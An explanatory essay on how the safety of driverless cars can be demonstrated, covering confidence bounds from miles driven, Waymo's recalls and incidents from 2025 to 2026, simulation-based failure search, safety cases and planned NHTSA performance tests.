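Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was at least as safe, its makers would need

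3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the first of these distances, but that distance is enough only if nobody died. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

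The record is much stronger for serious injuries, because human drivers cause them more often. The fleet had three fatal or serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.03 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Aviation engineers commonly aim for a harder target, less than one catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system per billion hours of flight. By the same rule, demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) concluded that testing could not establish such reliability for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that engineers who start with no opinion about a program's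 reliability, then see it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure.

### Two trials of one emergency

Now suppose that a particular emergency, such as a brake failure with people ahead, arises once per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 200 million miles will meet it about twice. If the cars cope both times, the upper bound on their failure rate, p, is the value at which two successes in a row would have a 5% chance:

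(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%.

Two successes therefore don't rule out a car that fails in three out of four such emergencies. The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as the fleet gains experience.

| Successes, with no failures | Miles needed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 million | 78% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 26% |
| 59 | 5.9 billion | 5% |
| 299 | 29.9 billion | 1% |

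The overall crash rate would hardly change even if the cars failed in all of these emergencies. If each failure seriously injured someone, the failures would add 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would roughly double to 0.02, and the company could still report 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Over 100 million miles, average human drivers would have about 21 serious crashes, so replacing them with these cars would spare many people even if the cars always failed in this one emergency. This is a good argument for allowing the cars on the road, and a reasonable one for treating the emergency as not very important. It is less convincing for two problems that both occurred in San Francisco: a shared fault that affects hundreds of cars at once, and harm that crash statistics do not count, such as a delayed ambulance.

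### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at the lights and blocked streets. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an article on a news aggregator, reports that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo suspended its service.

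Waymo explained the stoppage that month in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm this. During the power cut, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited for replies. Waymo also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

These 7,000 crossings are good evidence about how a single car handles a dark traffic light. For a fleet in a city that has lost its traffic lights, the whole day counts as one failed trial. The crossings were not independent, because each car's chance of getting through depended on how many others were requesting help.

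### School buses, closed lanes and police officers

Some of the fleet's other problems arose in common situations. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way and make it move off.

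The first known case happened on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which the car drove on while a student was crossing.

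In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Head Topics reports that in January 2026 a car stopped for a bus and then drove on because a remote agent had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. A software update would not necessarily prevent that mistake.

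Freeway construction zones caused a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced new precautions. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo changed those priorities and improved recognition, and its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

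Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three did on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California then banned the company's cars from its freeways, calling their operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its software in 4,488 vehicles before it had a permanent fix.

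Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes that autumn, so these incidents could not have affected its crash comparison, even if the comparison had included freeways.

The second recall that day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a repost of other coverage, describes a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

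Waymo's cars showed a different weakness in April, when one with nobody inside detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. As an interim repair, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions so that they would avoid faster roads when and where flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, but it does not make the controller better at responding to a flood that nobody forecast.

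### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can simulate rare emergencies instead of waiting for a fleet to meet them. But if they imitate only ordinary traffic, nearly every run will be uneventful. Random simulation of ACAS Xu missed collisions that an exhaustive search found, but an exhaustive search is impossible for a car in city traffic.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that on one trip in a million a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on an icy road, and that the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of these cases. The true risk from this situation is one collision in 10 million trips. To estimate that risk, an engineer simulates 10,000 trips and puts the pedestrian and the ice in half of them.

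1. About 5,000 trips include the dangerous situation, and about 500 end in a collision.
2. The situation is one in a million on the road but one in two in the simulation, so each collision counts as only 0.000001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.000002 of a collision.
3. The estimated risk is 500 × 0.000002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 10 million.

This estimate has a standard error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need around 5 billion trips to be as precise. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Shuo Feng and colleagues, describes a more sophisticated method that trains the surrounding vehicles to recognise when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative. Feng's team tried it with a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and estimated that it made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

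Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for ACAS X, searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning program controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as sensor errors and other people's movements. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses. Suppose the car will hit a pedestrian who suddenly sprints, which happens once in a million crossings. It will also hit one who hesitates (one in 100) while a sensor misplaces her by a metre (one in 1,000). This combination has a probability of one in 100,000, so the program selects it, and engineers learn about a failure ten times as likely as the first.

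Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). A version using neural networks needed fewer simulations than an older search technique and found collisions that were more likely to occur. But such a search often finds collisions that no driver could have avoided, or the same kind of collision repeatedly. Anthony Corso and colleagues addressed both problems in 2019, partly by rewarding the program for collisions in which the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The search then found a wider range of useful failures, but this kind of search only produces examples and doesn't measure how often failures occur.

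Engineers can also rebuild real crashes in simulation and replace one of the drivers with their own car. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not very surprising, since a car that never speeds or runs a red light will not start many fatal crashes. The second is more relevant to emergencies because the danger came from someone else.

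The starting point of such a reconstruction affects what it can show. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This fairly compares reactions once the child appeared. But NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, and a careful driver might have passed the school more slowly.

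The most serious objection to all these methods is that the simulator must be accurate in the situations where data are scarcest. If the pedestrian in the icy-road example steps out once in 100,000 trips rather than the assumed once in a million, the real risk is ten times the estimate, and simulating a billion more trips would not reveal the error. The simulated ice may also be less slippery than real ice, or the simulated sensors may detect a pedestrian through fog that would hide her from real sensors.

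A simulator also has to include the relevant parts of the system. A perfect simulation of one car at a dark traffic light would not have predicted the trouble in San Francisco, because it would have left out the queue for remote staff. Engineers can correct a simulator by comparing it with real driving, but they have little real data on the rarest emergencies.

### Safety cases and software updates

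No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. UL 4600, a US standard for automated vehicles that Koopman helped write, requires one. Developers must state their claims, support them with evidence and consider a long list of things that might go wrong, but the standard does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark.

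For instance, a developer might claim that its fleet can cope with failed traffic lights. It could support this by showing that the cars recognise a dark traffic light, that they cross safely when their confidence is high, and that remote staff respond quickly when it is low. Image tests could support the first claim and simulations the second. The third would need evidence about staffing on the worst day, not an average one. UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep measuring whether such claims hold in service, so they could notice rising waiting times before staff fall too far behind to catch up.

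Waymo uses a safety case and internal approval criteria to decide whether to release software, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics. This is the right order, because a release's crash statistics can't justify releasing it when they can only be collected afterward.

A safety case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want to show that their system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod had assumed from the start that it was safe and had missed serious hazards. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment partly for this reason.

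Software updates make the evidence harder to interpret. Waymo combines the miles from all its past software releases, as researchers often do when measuring the effect of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. This is reasonable for estimating how much good the technology has done so far, but the total is weaker evidence about the next software release.

If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and Waymo replaces the software every eight weeks, each version covers 32 million miles. If a version has no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate is 3/32, or about 0.09 per million miles, which is less than half the human rate. One version's record can therefore provide useful evidence about serious crashes in general. But a version has only about a 27% chance of encountering an emergency that arises once per 100 million miles, and Waymo will probably replace it before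 it encounters another.

Evidence about older versions still has some value, especially if an update changes little. Engineers can rerun every past failure in simulation before they release a new version, which should catch most old faults that return. But the school-bus fault was new, because it came from an old feature acting on new predictions. Waymo discovered it within weeks because its cars encounter school buses often. A similar fault in the response to a rare emergency could go unnoticed for as long as that version is in use.

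### The tests NHTSA is planning

No US federal standard yet tests how well an automated car drives. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies", the driving skills such a car must have, and set an objective, repeatable test for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements, which he hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends (Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*).

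A Department of Transportation strategy published in September 2026 describes a first notice on performance standards as still in development, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*. NHTSA had scheduled that notice for October, but The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) does not list it among the agency's recent actions. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance on software updates, remote operation and encounters with emergency crews.

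Encounters with emergency responders have become a priority for the Department. In July, it urged developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, and called a car that cannot deal with them safely "a danger to the general public" (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

Repeatable tests would help with known situations like these. NHTSA could require a car to remain stopped when a lorry briefly hides the officer who stopped it, and could repeat the test after every major update. Each test would need many runs with different officers, vehicles and weather, because ten passes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Manufacturers might also tune their cars to the published tests, which would make a pass weaker evidence of how the cars handle slightly different situations.

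An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that the standards should also cover situations outside a car's normal rules. Manufacturers would have to show that the car recognises such a situation, takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. This would be a useful addition, but recognition is the hardest of the three to test. In some of the freeway incidents, the software did not recognise the construction zone, so a safe default for construction zones would not have helped.
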